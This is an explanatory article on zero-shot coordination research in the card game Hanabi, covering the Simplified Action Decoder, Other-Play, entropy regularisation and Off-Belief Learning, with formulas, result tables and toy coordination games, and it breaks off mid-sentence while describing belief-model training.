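# Zero-shot coordination in Hanabi: Simplified Action Decoder, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning

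## How does self-play learn to communicate in Hanabi, and what did the Simplified Action Decoder add?

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building AI agents that cooperate well with partners they have never met, without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game designed by Antoine Bauza. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have only a few hints to tell each other what to play. Between 2019 and 2021, Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published three training methods for the game. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), discussed first here, shows how well agents can learn to signal to copies of themselves, while Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning aim to train agents that cooperate with strangers.

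### The game, and what a hint can mean

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the other player can see. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores one point for each card in the stacks, so a perfect score is 25.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A played card joins its stack if it is the next one needed; if not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight hint tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns one token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after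 somebody draws the last card. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Some researchers let it keep its points, which makes their scores slightly higher.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), who set Hanabi up as an AI benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*, counted enough tokens for at most 29 hints in a game: eight at the start, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play.

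Suppose that at the start of a game one player names green and points at a single card in the other's hand. The rules guarantee that this card is green and that the other four are not. This information is grounded, meaning that it holds whatever the hinter's reasons were. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so if the receiver sees no green card in the other player's hand, the chance that the card is playable is three in ten, which is risky with only three lives. But if both players follow the rule that a colour hint means "play that card", the receiver can play it at once. A shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content is called a convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) explains the distinction with a similar green card example.

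Human players learn a lot from what hints imply beyond their literal content. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) replayed 425 two-player games from the website hanab.live. For every card a human played, they computed the chance of failure from only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. Some of the gap may not come from conventions in the strict sense, since a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards would also produce one. The site's community also publishes a system of conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller among casual players.

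### Training with oneself

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action from what it has seen and done so far. In self-play, one training process controls every seat, and the agent is both trained and tested with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle et al., 2026) defines the cross-play score of two such agents as their average score over both ways of seating them. If a method's average cross-play score is close to its average self-play score, its agents play about as well with a partner from another run as with a copy. A large gap suggests that the agents learned arbitrary conventions specific to their own run.

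In zero-shot coordination, several designers must agree on a learning method, without agreeing on any strategy, so that the agents they train separately play well together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) first framed the problem this way. Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem in which the partner may be any human or machine, and the agent often gets a chance to study that partner. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues proposed giving the agent ten recorded games of its future teammate.

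Self-play doesn't specify what a hint should mean, so conventions develop from chance. An untrained network might happen to hint red slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The partner, a copy of the same network, then does slightly better by playing its newest card after a red hint. That makes the red hint more useful, and the pattern becomes a convention. This process can fail to start, because players have no reason to heed hints that carry no useful information, and no reason to give useful hints that their partners ignore. When Bard and colleagues trained one learning agent 50 separate times on the two-player game, roughly a third of the runs stalled below 15 points.

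The Hanabi benchmark came with an open-source program, the Hanabi Learning Environment, and a set of reference scores. Rainbow, an agent design first built for Atari games, averaged 20.64 with two players after 100 million turns of training. An actor-critic agent, which learns both a policy and an estimate of expected score, averaged 22.73 after 20 billion turns, which took perhaps 100 years of processor time. SmartBot, a hand-written program, averaged 22.99. With five players, the two learning agents averaged 15.26 and 16.80, while the best hand-written program averaged 24.89.

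### How random moves blur a signal

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) builds on Q-learning. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future score if it takes a given action now and the actions it rates highest from then on. The action with the highest Q-value is called the greedy action. An agent that always acted greedily would tend to stick with the first passable strategy it found, so during training the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

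In a game for one, these random moves cost a few points during training and little else. In Hanabi they also damage communication, because the partner is trying to work out why the move happened. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out the damage with Bayes' rule. Let h be a hand that the observer might be holding, and B(h) the observer's belief in it, meaning the probability it assigns to that hand before the partner moves. Let |U| be the number of possible actions. Let g(h) equal 1 if the observed move u is the partner's greedy move when the observer holds h, and 0 otherwise. In slightly simplified notation, the belief after the move is

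P(h | u) = ((1 − ε) · g(h) + ε/|U|) · B(h) / (ε/|U| + (1 − ε) · Σ g(h′) · B(h′))

where the sum runs over all possible hands h′. The term ε/|U| is the chance that a random pick lands on this particular move. It is the same for every hand, so it carries no information, and it keeps alive hands that the move ought to have ruled out. At ε = 1 the belief does not change at all.

Suppose 100 hands are equally likely, a move is greedy for exactly one of them, and the exploration rate ε is 0.1. The two-player game has 20 actions (five plays, five discards, five colour hints, five rank hints), so ε/|U| is 0.005. For the hand where the move is greedy, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.905 × 0.01 = 0.00905 and the denominator is 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.014. Seeing the move therefore raises the belief in that hand from 0.01 to about 0.65, whereas without exploration it would rise to 1. The remaining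 0.35 is spread over the 99 hands for which a greedy partner would never have made the move.

Exploration does most harm to rare, precise signals, which are useful to a team short of hint tokens. If the move were greedy in ten of the 100 hands, those ten would together still get about 95 per cent of the belief. If it were greedy in one hand out of a thousand, that hand would get only about 15 per cent. These figures are a best case, because the agents do not compute the formula. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of the game so far, has to learn to approximate it.

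### Two ways out

While at DeepMind, Foerster had already found one remedy with Song and other colleagues, published as *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent, BAD, randomly draws a whole table that assigns a move to every teammate's hand the acting player might see, instead of randomising individual moves. A shared random seed lets all players know which table is in use. Training can therefore try unusual tables, but each table fully determines the move from the cards the acting player sees, so observers can rule out every hand for which the table lists a different move.

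BAD learned conventions this way. When an agent hinted red or yellow, the partner played its newest card on its next turn in more than 80 per cent of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the information shared between the agents came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting. The method required a lot of computation and was specialised to Hanabi. A two-player game can start from about 62 trillion combinations of hands, so BAD approximates the beliefs by sampling 3,000 hands per update in training. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, and the final agent took 16.3 billion steps. They also had to build Hanabi's card-counting logic into the belief calculation by hand.

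Hu and Foerster noticed that the partner's belief update needs the greedy action as information and does not need the game to carry it out. SAD therefore keeps ordinary random exploration and adds one input. On each turn of a training game the acting agent has a greedy action, and the exploration rule then decides whether the game executes that action or a random one. Both players see what happened, as usual. On the next turn the training program also hands the partner the greedy action, whether or not the game executed it. The terms with ε drop out of the update:

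P(h | u*) = g(h) · B(h) / Σ g(h′) · B(h′)

Here u* is the greedy action, and g(h) now marks the hands in which u* would be greedy. In the worked example, the belief goes to 1 even when the executed move was a random discard.

In a real game, giving agents a teammate's greedy move as an extra input would be cheating. It is allowed during training because one program controls all the players and can pass any information between them, as long as the finished agents can play from their own observations. They can, because exploration is off at test time, so the move a player makes is its greedy move. Each agent copies the move it has just observed into the extra input.

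Hu and Foerster added an optional auxiliary task for the network to learn alongside the Q-values. The agent predicts whether each card in its own hand is playable, discardable or not known to be either. The training program has access to the true cards and adds the prediction error to the loss. This is meant to push the network to decode the partner's signals into facts about its own cards.

### What it was worth

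The first test was a toy game that Foerster and colleagues had devised for BAD. Each of two players privately receives one of two cards. The first player picks one of three actions, and the second sees that action before picking one too. The players can score 8 points every time by ignoring their cards. They can score the full 10 in every deal only if the first player's action reveals that player's card. Over 100 runs, plain Q-learning averaged about 9.5 points, and the same learner with the greedy action as an extra input averaged 9.97.

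For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each variant 13 times and tested every agent on 100,000 games. The main baseline was a value-decomposition network (VDN), which estimates the value of the team's joint action by adding the players' individual Q-values. SAD adds the greedy-action input to this agent. In independent Q-learning, the simplest version, each player treats the others as part of the environment. The table gives mean scores over the 13 runs, except that the two-player figure for the auxiliary task comes from Hu and colleagues' later paper on Off-Belief Learning.

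| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD | SAD with auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 24.02 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 23.56 |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 22.78 |
| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 21.47 |

With two players, SAD's lead over VDN is 0.04 points, about the size of the statistical error, though it wins slightly more games perfectly (47.9 per cent against 45.0). With three players it has no lead. Its clear gain is with five players, where it scores almost a point more than VDN and wins 7.2 per cent of games perfectly, against VDN's 2.3. The auxiliary task helps with two players and hurts with more, and Hu and Foerster left the reason as an open question.

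The best single two-player SAD agent, trained with the auxiliary task, averaged 24.08. BAD averaged 23.92 under the same strict scoring, although it was trained for lenient scoring, and it won more perfect games (58.6 per cent against 56.1). The best VDN run also averaged slightly more than BAD, at 23.96. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from the efficient, recurrent form of Q-learning that SAD builds on, and less from the greedy-action input. This Q-learning ran on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics cards. With five players, the best SAD agent reached 23.01, well below the hand-written program's 24.89. That program uses modular arithmetic to encode information for every teammate in each hint, a scheme borrowed from logic puzzles about coloured hats. Hu and Foerster suggested that SAD falls short because it does not deliberately search among possible conventions.

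The gains with two players may be small simply because most training games included very little exploration. The 80 parallel workers that generated the games explored at different rates, from one move in ten down to one in a hundred million, and by the published formula only twelve explored more than one move in a hundred. In most games, exploration therefore did little to obscure the meaning of players' actions, which is the problem SAD addresses. Every experiment used the same set of rates, so the results can't show whether this explanation is right.

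SAD remained among the top-scoring methods for a while. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) reports that it reached 24.6 with two players when combined with a search procedure, in which the agents simulate possible continuations before they move. Later results weakened the case for the greedy-action input. In an appendix to the Off-Belief Learning paper, Hu and colleagues reran the old methods on faster software that generated far more games in the same time. After 40 hours of training, plain VDN averaged 24.27 with two players and SAD 24.26. With three players, VDN averaged 24.32 and SAD 24.24. Given enough data, the baseline learned to signal just as well without the greedy-action input. The auxiliary task no longer raised self-play scores either, although it still improved cross-play considerably.

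For comparison, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the best general-purpose language models tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged around 15 to 18 points. These models had not trained specifically for Hanabi, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The BAD, VDN and SAD scores above all come from agents playing with copies of themselves. SAD agents from separate training runs averaged only 2.52 points when they played together.

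## Why do self-play agents fail with strangers, and how far does Other-Play fix it?

The score of 2.52 comes from the paper that introduced Other-Play, in which Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents, three with each of four network designs, and paired every agent with every other. The same agents averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves.

To find out why the agents failed with strangers, the researchers recorded 1,000 self-play games per agent and counted which move tended to follow which. One agent hinted the fifth colour to ask its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as a request to play the second card. Either rule works well when an agent plays with a copy of itself. When these two agents play together, the first asks for a discard and the second instead plays its second card, which it may know nothing about.

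The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the rules favour neither reading. Swapping red and blue on every card and in every hint is a symmetry of the game, because it leaves the rules and scores unchanged. Any strategy that gives red a special meaning therefore has an equivalent that gives blue that meaning and scores exactly as well. Nothing in self-play favours one over the other, so chance determines which one a run learns.

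### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

Self-play agents learn to choose one of the 1.0 levers, because an agent paired with a copy of itself has no reason to accept less. Agents from separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. If both instead chose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both single out from the description of the game, they would earn 0.9 every time.

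If the partner was trained by self-play, though, pulling the 0.9 lever scores nothing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. An agent that expects self-play partners should pick one of the 1.0 levers at random, while one built for zero-shot coordination should pull the 0.9 lever.

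With real levers, people might agree on the leftmost one, or on one painted red. The lever game rules this out by assuming that the players share no labels. Language models do have labels, but these don't always help them coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, asked several models to write programs for a lever game in which one lever gave the highest reward, 1.01, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Programs from different models therefore often picked different levers, although the models had been instructed to aim for high cross-play.

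### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play builds the reasoning behind the 0.9 lever into training. Write J(π¹, π²) for the expected score when the first player follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-Play maximises a different quantity:

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, E_φ is the equally weighted average over all symmetries, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy π² after relabelling by φ. If π² plays its newest card after a red hint and φ swaps red and blue, then φ(π²) plays its newest card after a blue hint.

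In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine 1.0 levers and leave the 0.9 lever in place. Under Other-Play, a policy of always pulling the third 1.0 lever scores only 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. The 0.9 lever still scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues ran self-play and Other-Play with 30 random seeds, and the Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with strangers.

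In Hanabi, a convention that gives red a special meaning works only when the relabelling leaves red unchanged, which happens one time in five. Otherwise the partner looks for the signal in another colour. A rule that treats all colours alike works every time, so training favours it.

Hu and colleagues show that J_OP equals the score two players would get if each independently relabelled its policy at random. From this they argue that if several designers have to pick a training method and cannot share labels, Other-Play is the best choice for all of them, and none gains by switching.

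At the start of each Other-Play training game, the program draws a separate random permutation of the five colours for each player, from the 120 possible. One player may see cards as green that the other sees as white, and the program translates the hints between them. Each player sees an ordinary game of Hanabi, and the rest of the training algorithm is unchanged. Hu and colleagues added this step to SAD, with and without the auxiliary task of predicting which cards are playable.

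| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raises cross-play scores by nearly 13 points and barely lowers self-play scores. Surprisingly, the auxiliary task alone improves cross-play more than Other-Play does, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions, but they did not test this separately. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task raises cross-play by another 4.4 points, but by only 1.4 if the worst agent in each group is left out. Much of the extra gain therefore seems to come from preventing the occasional agent that hardly any other agent can play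 with.

The results also depend on the network. Among the SAD agents trained with Other-Play, those with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Agents with more complex networks developed a wider range of strategies, and their cross-play scores were lower. The average of 15.32 therefore includes both excellent pairs and much weaker ones, and would probably have been higher if all twelve agents had used the simplest network.

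### Twenty people from a board-game club

Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy first check, because agents that fail with others trained the same way are unlikely to succeed with people. To test whether success in cross-play carries over to people, they recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play bot, also trained with the auxiliary task, and one with a self-play bot, the published SAD agent with the best cross-play score. The players learned nothing about the bots beforehand, and the order of the two games alternated. For each deck, one person played with the Other-Play bot and a different person played with the self-play bot.

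People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play bot by running out of lives, compared with 85 per cent with the self-play bot. Over the 20 shared decks, the Other-Play bot did better on 15, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. If the bots were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in a thousand.

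In these averages, teams keep their points after the third mistake. Under the published rules, 17 of the self-play bot's 20 games would have scored zero, and so would 9 of the Other-Play bot's. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Other-Play, because the self-play bot came from the earlier SAD project, which generated training games at half the speed.

The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. That is close to the scores of the best Other-Play agents, yet the bot still failed with people. One of Hu and colleagues' unsuccessful experiments suggests how this can happen. They trained two separate populations of four agents each, hoping that variety within a population would prevent private conventions. The two populations used colour hints quite differently, but agents from different populations still averaged about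 20 points together because they seldom gave colour hints. People do give them, so the mismatch would have mattered immediately with human partners.

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, found that Other-Play agents also underperform when paired with agents trained by other algorithms. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, criticize Hanabi research for narrowing its focus from ad hoc teamwork to partners trained with the same algorithm. They acknowledge that there may be no fixed strategy that works with every competent partner, and they favor agents that adapt to a new partner within a few games.

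### Conventions that survive, and ties

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on telling one colour from another. Among the SAD agents trained with Other-Play in Hu and colleagues' tests, the one with the best cross-play score used colour hints mostly to tell its partner to save a card, or to narrow down a card's identity in combination with a later rank hint. Experienced players don't usually play like this, but it is easy to follow. That agent's worst partner used hints of every colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is as arbitrary as anything self-play produces, but Other-Play doesn't remove it because relabelling the colours doesn't change it.

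Treutlein and colleagues showed that the problem is inherent in Other-Play. They first formalized coordination between designers who share no labels as a problem they call label-free coordination. Each designer trains a team on the same game with randomly scrambled labels, and then one player from each team joins a new team to play the game. The task is to find one learning algorithm to recommend to all the designers. Treutlein and colleagues then found a small game where the Other-Play objective has two best solutions that don't work together, although Hu and colleagues had assumed it has only one.

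The game has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 point for pulling the same lever and lose 1 for pulling different ones, and before the second round each sees what the other pulled. They can only pull at random in the first round, so they average zero there. If they match, they can either both repeat that lever or both switch to the other. If they miss, they pull at random again. Either rule guarantees a point after a first-round match, so the players average 0.5 over the whole game. No relabelling of the levers turns one rule into the other. But when a player who repeats meets one who switches, they always miss after a first-round match, and they average −0.5 over the game. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play learned different rules in different runs, and agents from separate runs often clashed.

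Treutlein and colleagues think the same cause may explain why SAD with Other-Play scores over 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. If so, longer or better training would not close the gap. The "fifth card" convention fits this explanation. The near-perfect results with small networks don't contradict it, since a small network may be unable to learn most of the competing solutions.

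Treutlein and colleagues proposed that every designer break ties in the same way. Each designer trains a batch of Other-Play policies, ranks them with an agreed function and enters the top one. Treutlein and colleagues used a neural network with random weights, generated from an agreed seed, as the function. A program first replaces all labels in each record of play with their order of appearance, and the network then assigns the record a number. They proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking function is an optimal solution to the label-free problem. In experiments with batches of up to 32 policies, cross-play scores came close to the best possible.

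Treutlein and colleagues do not regard this as a success. The designers have agreed on a random network in advance, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without such conventions. They conclude that a problem whose optimal solution permits this is the wrong problem. A tie-break such as "repeat what worked" would fit the original aim, but the formal problem does not distinguish a sensible tie-break from a random one.

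Some games have no sensible tie-break. In the second example from Treutlein and colleagues, one of the two players has an extra task in the last round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. Other-Play's best policies use this difference to have one particular player change levers after a miss while the other stays put, but nothing in the game determines which player should change. They would prefer both players to choose at random, but random choice scores lower in the label-free problem, so no optimal algorithm for that problem learns it.

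They suggest that designers should be free to share the general idea of an algorithm, but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Wolski and colleagues have since tried something close to this with Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. They varied details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions, and separate teams working from a written description might differ in ways that this team didn't test.

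Other-Play also falls short when players must agree on one of several equivalent options during the game. In a test from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two players spend seven turns pointing at cards, then each privately picks one of five. They score only if they pick the same card. Other-Play prevents a rule like "always take green", but doesn't help the agents agree on another card. Cross-play improved when each agent could also see where its partner's visual attention was and learned to follow it.

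### Finding the symmetries, or doing without them

Other-Play also requires someone to specify the game's symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, where the colours are clearly interchangeable. In a large game with less obvious structure, finding every symmetry can be infeasible. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) proposed using trained policies to recover only the relabellings that lead to good but incompatible strategies.

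Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) loosened the definition of a symmetry in *Expected Return Symmetries*. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, even if it doesn't preserve the rules of the game. For instance, it could exchange a colour hint for a rank hint, as long as a team that relabels everything else to match still scores well.

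In the Hanabi experiment, each simulated designer trains six self-play policies. It then picks two actions to swap and trains a network to relabel what the players see, so that the six policies still score well after the swap. It tries 64 swaps, keeps the 11 relabellings that lose the fewest points and runs Other-Play with those. The designers share neither policies nor relabellings.

Muglich and colleagues replaced SAD with PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. Plain PPO agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations raised this to 8.61, and with the 11 learned relabellings it reached 21.64, while self-play fell only from 24.04 to 23.74. So most of the incompatibility in these agents was unrelated to colour. The method worked less well in the cooking game OvercookedV2, where cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but self-play fell from 162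 to 28. It also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

A much simpler change has since produced higher scores than these. Training methods like PPO usually include an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability across actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. They didn't have to supply any symmetries. Average cross-play in two-player Hanabi rose from 15.45 to 24.45, almost level with self-play at 24.48. With three players, it rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

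A strong bonus keeps pushing the policy towards equal probabilities, so a slight early preference for one colour fades before it can grow into a convention. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of training, a bonus above some threshold makes every run reach the same policy, whatever its starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. Baselines in this field also depend heavily on settings. Forkel and colleagues' PPO agents with the ordinary bonus scored nearly four times as much in cross-play as Muglich and colleagues' plain PPO agents.

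All runs may agree on a policy that is still bad. In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play properly. Forkel and colleagues also describe a small game in which one player sees a hidden animal and can give up 8 points to show it to the other, who earns the team 10 points by naming it. Showing the animal is the best plan that needs no private code, but only if the partner then reliably names it. The randomness that prevents private codes also makes the partner unreliable, so the first player learns to take a safe single point instead.

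## How does Off-Belief Learning stop agents from inventing private meanings?

Other-Play and the entropy bonus limit which conventions can form, but an agent can still learn to attach hidden meanings to its partner's moves. Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues presented in 2021, sets how the agent interprets those moves. During training, each player looks for the best action assuming that a fixed policy π0, known to all designers, made every past move and that π1, the policy being trained, will make every future one. In the simplest case, π0 picks legal moves at random.

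The assumption about past moves is deliberately false, because π1 actually made those moves. It works against private codes because a player who treats its partner's past moves as random can't learn to decode them, so the partner gains nothing by sending a code.

### The rule in symbols

Write τⁱ for everything player i has seen and done so far, and τ for a full history of the game, including the cards that player i can't see. The belief B_π0(τ | τⁱ) is the probability of that full history if everyone had followed π0. The value of an action a is then

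Q(a | τⁱ) = Σ_τ B_π0(τ | τⁱ) · [ R(τ, a) + V_π1(τ, a) ]

R(τ, a) is the number of points the action earns at once, and V_π1(τ, a) is the expected number of points from the rest of the game if everyone follows π1 from then on. This value is counterfactual, since π0 didn't really make the earlier moves. A softmax rule turns the values into a policy:

π1(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(a′ | τⁱ)/T)

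The temperature T sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. When T is close to zero, the policy almost always picks the action with the highest value. Actions with equal values get equal probabilities at any temperature.

A random π0 chooses its moves without regard to the cards, so its choice of hint carries no information beyond the hint's literal content, which is always true because Hanabi doesn't allow false hints. The belief therefore contains only grounded information, the same literal reading against which Fukushima and colleagues measured human play.

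The agent still learns to give useful hints, because the partner who moves next follows π1 and makes sensible use of what the rules guarantee. If two hints together show that a card is the green 1, the partner will play it. Hu and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, OBL with a random π0 produces the best policy for players who use only grounded information.

Hu and colleagues point out that self-play agents would still develop conventions even if they received the grounded beliefs as an extra input, and that the input would lose its meaning.

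### The cat-or-dog game

The hidden-animal game from Forkel and colleagues is a variant of one that Hu and colleagues used to test OBL. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob can't see the animal. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can name the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain 0.5.

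The value of each choice depends on how Bob will respond:

| Alice's choice | Bob shares her light code | Bob follows OBL with a random π0 | Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the light | 10 | 0.5 | (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3 ≈ 0.17 |
| Remove the barrier | −5 + 10 = 5 | −5 + 10 = 5 | −5 + 0.17 = −4.83 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents learn to signal "cat" or "dog" with a light, and they score 10 when paired with their own copies. But "on" can mean either animal, so separately trained agents may learn opposite codes. When Hu and colleagues paired ten such agents with one another, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

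Under OBL, Bob treats the light as a random choice, so he still considers both animals equally likely. Guessing would earn 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. Alice does better by removing the barrier, for a net 5 points, and the agents from all ten runs did this. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) uses a similar game to explain why a code dies out in training even if Alice happens to start with one. Bob never responds to it, so she eventually learns to give up points to show him the truth.

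The last column matters for two older ideas from behavioural game theory. In k-level reasoning, each level learns the best response to the level below, starting from a random player. In a cognitive hierarchy, each level responds to a mixture of all lower levels. The first level of either should end the game for 1 point, because a random Bob makes no use of what Alice shows him. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the cognitive hierarchy started this way, then moved directly to private light codes without learning to remove the barrier. The mixture may be part of the reason. If half of Alice's partners still act at random and the other half correctly name an animal they can see, removing the barrier earns only about 0.08 on average.

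Hayler and colleagues gave the same game to language models and told them to aim for high cross-play. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the OBL solution, and greater capability didn't reliably help. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The models consistently chose the safe 5 points when Hayler and colleagues gave them all the same written principles of coordination.

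### Why separate runs should agree

Hu and colleagues proved that each π0 leads to exactly one π1. Nothing follows the last move of a game, so the value of each possible last move depends only on the rules and on beliefs that π0 fixes. The softmax rule turns these values into a single set of probabilities. The value of each possible second-to-last move depends on similarly fixed beliefs and on the probabilities already determined for the last move. Repeating this step backwards determines the probabilities for every move up to the first. The argument fails in self-play because the beliefs at the last move depend on how players chose their earlier moves, and those choices depend on how the last player will interpret them.

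The proof applies only to games of limited length, because it starts from the last move. All designers must use the same π0, which must give every legal move a nonzero probability. Otherwise, the belief after a move with zero probability under π0 would be undefined. The temperature must be above zero, because at zero, different runs could break ties differently.

OBL also needs players to take turns if it is to produce a unique policy. If two players move at once and score only when their moves match, OBL could settle on either matching pair. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player, who then assumes that π0 made it. This restores uniqueness, though the resulting policy may depend on the order.

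A unique policy can still be a poor one. In the ten-lever game with a random π0, the second player assumes that the first pulled each lever with probability 0.1, so it values a 1.0 lever at 0.1 and the 0.9 lever at 0.09. At a very low temperature, it picks at random among the nine 1.0 levers, and the first player can match that choice only one time in nine. OBL would therefore average about 0.11, as self-play agents do with strangers, while Other-Play averages 0.9.

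Hu and colleagues also proved that π1 scores at least as well as π0 in self-play, apart from a loss that vanishes as the temperature approaches zero. The argument works backward from the last move. If a team follows π0 and switches only its last move to π1, then π0 has made every earlier move, so the beliefs are correct and the switch can't hurt. The same holds for the second-to-last move, and so on back to the first. This guarantees little when π0 is random, because a random policy scores close to zero in Hanabi, but it is more useful when π0 is a better policy.

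### Bringing conventions back

Good human players rely on conventions, and an agent that reads every hint literally wastes information. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure for levels 2 to 4, each time using the policy from the level below as π0.

A level-2 player interprets a hint as if a level-1 player had given it. Level-1 players tend to hint at useful cards, so a hinted card is more likely to be playable than the hint's literal content implies. Acting on this is a convention, but it follows from how level-1 players behave rather than from chance events in training, as self-play conventions do. If adding another level left the policy unchanged, a player's beliefs about its partner would be correct, and at a low temperature neither player could gain much by unilaterally changing strategy.

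In Hanabi, more than 60 per cent of the cards that level 1 played had a known colour and rank. Roughly another 28 per cent had only a known rank, and those that Hu and colleagues inspected were safe to play whatever their colour. Higher levels played fewer fully known cards and relied more on what their partner's behaviour implied.

At every level, an OBL agent expects both players to play well in the future. In k-level reasoning, an agent instead expects its partner to keep playing one level below, so a weak lower level limits how well the agent plays.

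### Learning from a hand that might have been

Computing exact beliefs is impractical in a game as large as Hanabi. One alternative is to let π0 play up to some turn and have π1 take over from there, which makes the beliefs correct. But a random π0 seldom reaches the positions that skilled players do, so most of the training would be wasted.

Hu and colleagues instead train a recurrent network, the belief model, on games played by π0. It learns to predict a player's hidden cards, from the oldest to the newest, using what that player has seen. Then π1 plays full games with itself. When Alice picks an action, the real game carries it out as usual. Meanwhile, the belief model samples a hand that she might be holding, and the program sets up a copy of the game with that hand in place of her real one. It carries out the same action there, lets Bob respond to the sampled hand with the current π1,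 and stops at Alice's next turn. Her Q-value for the action then moves towards

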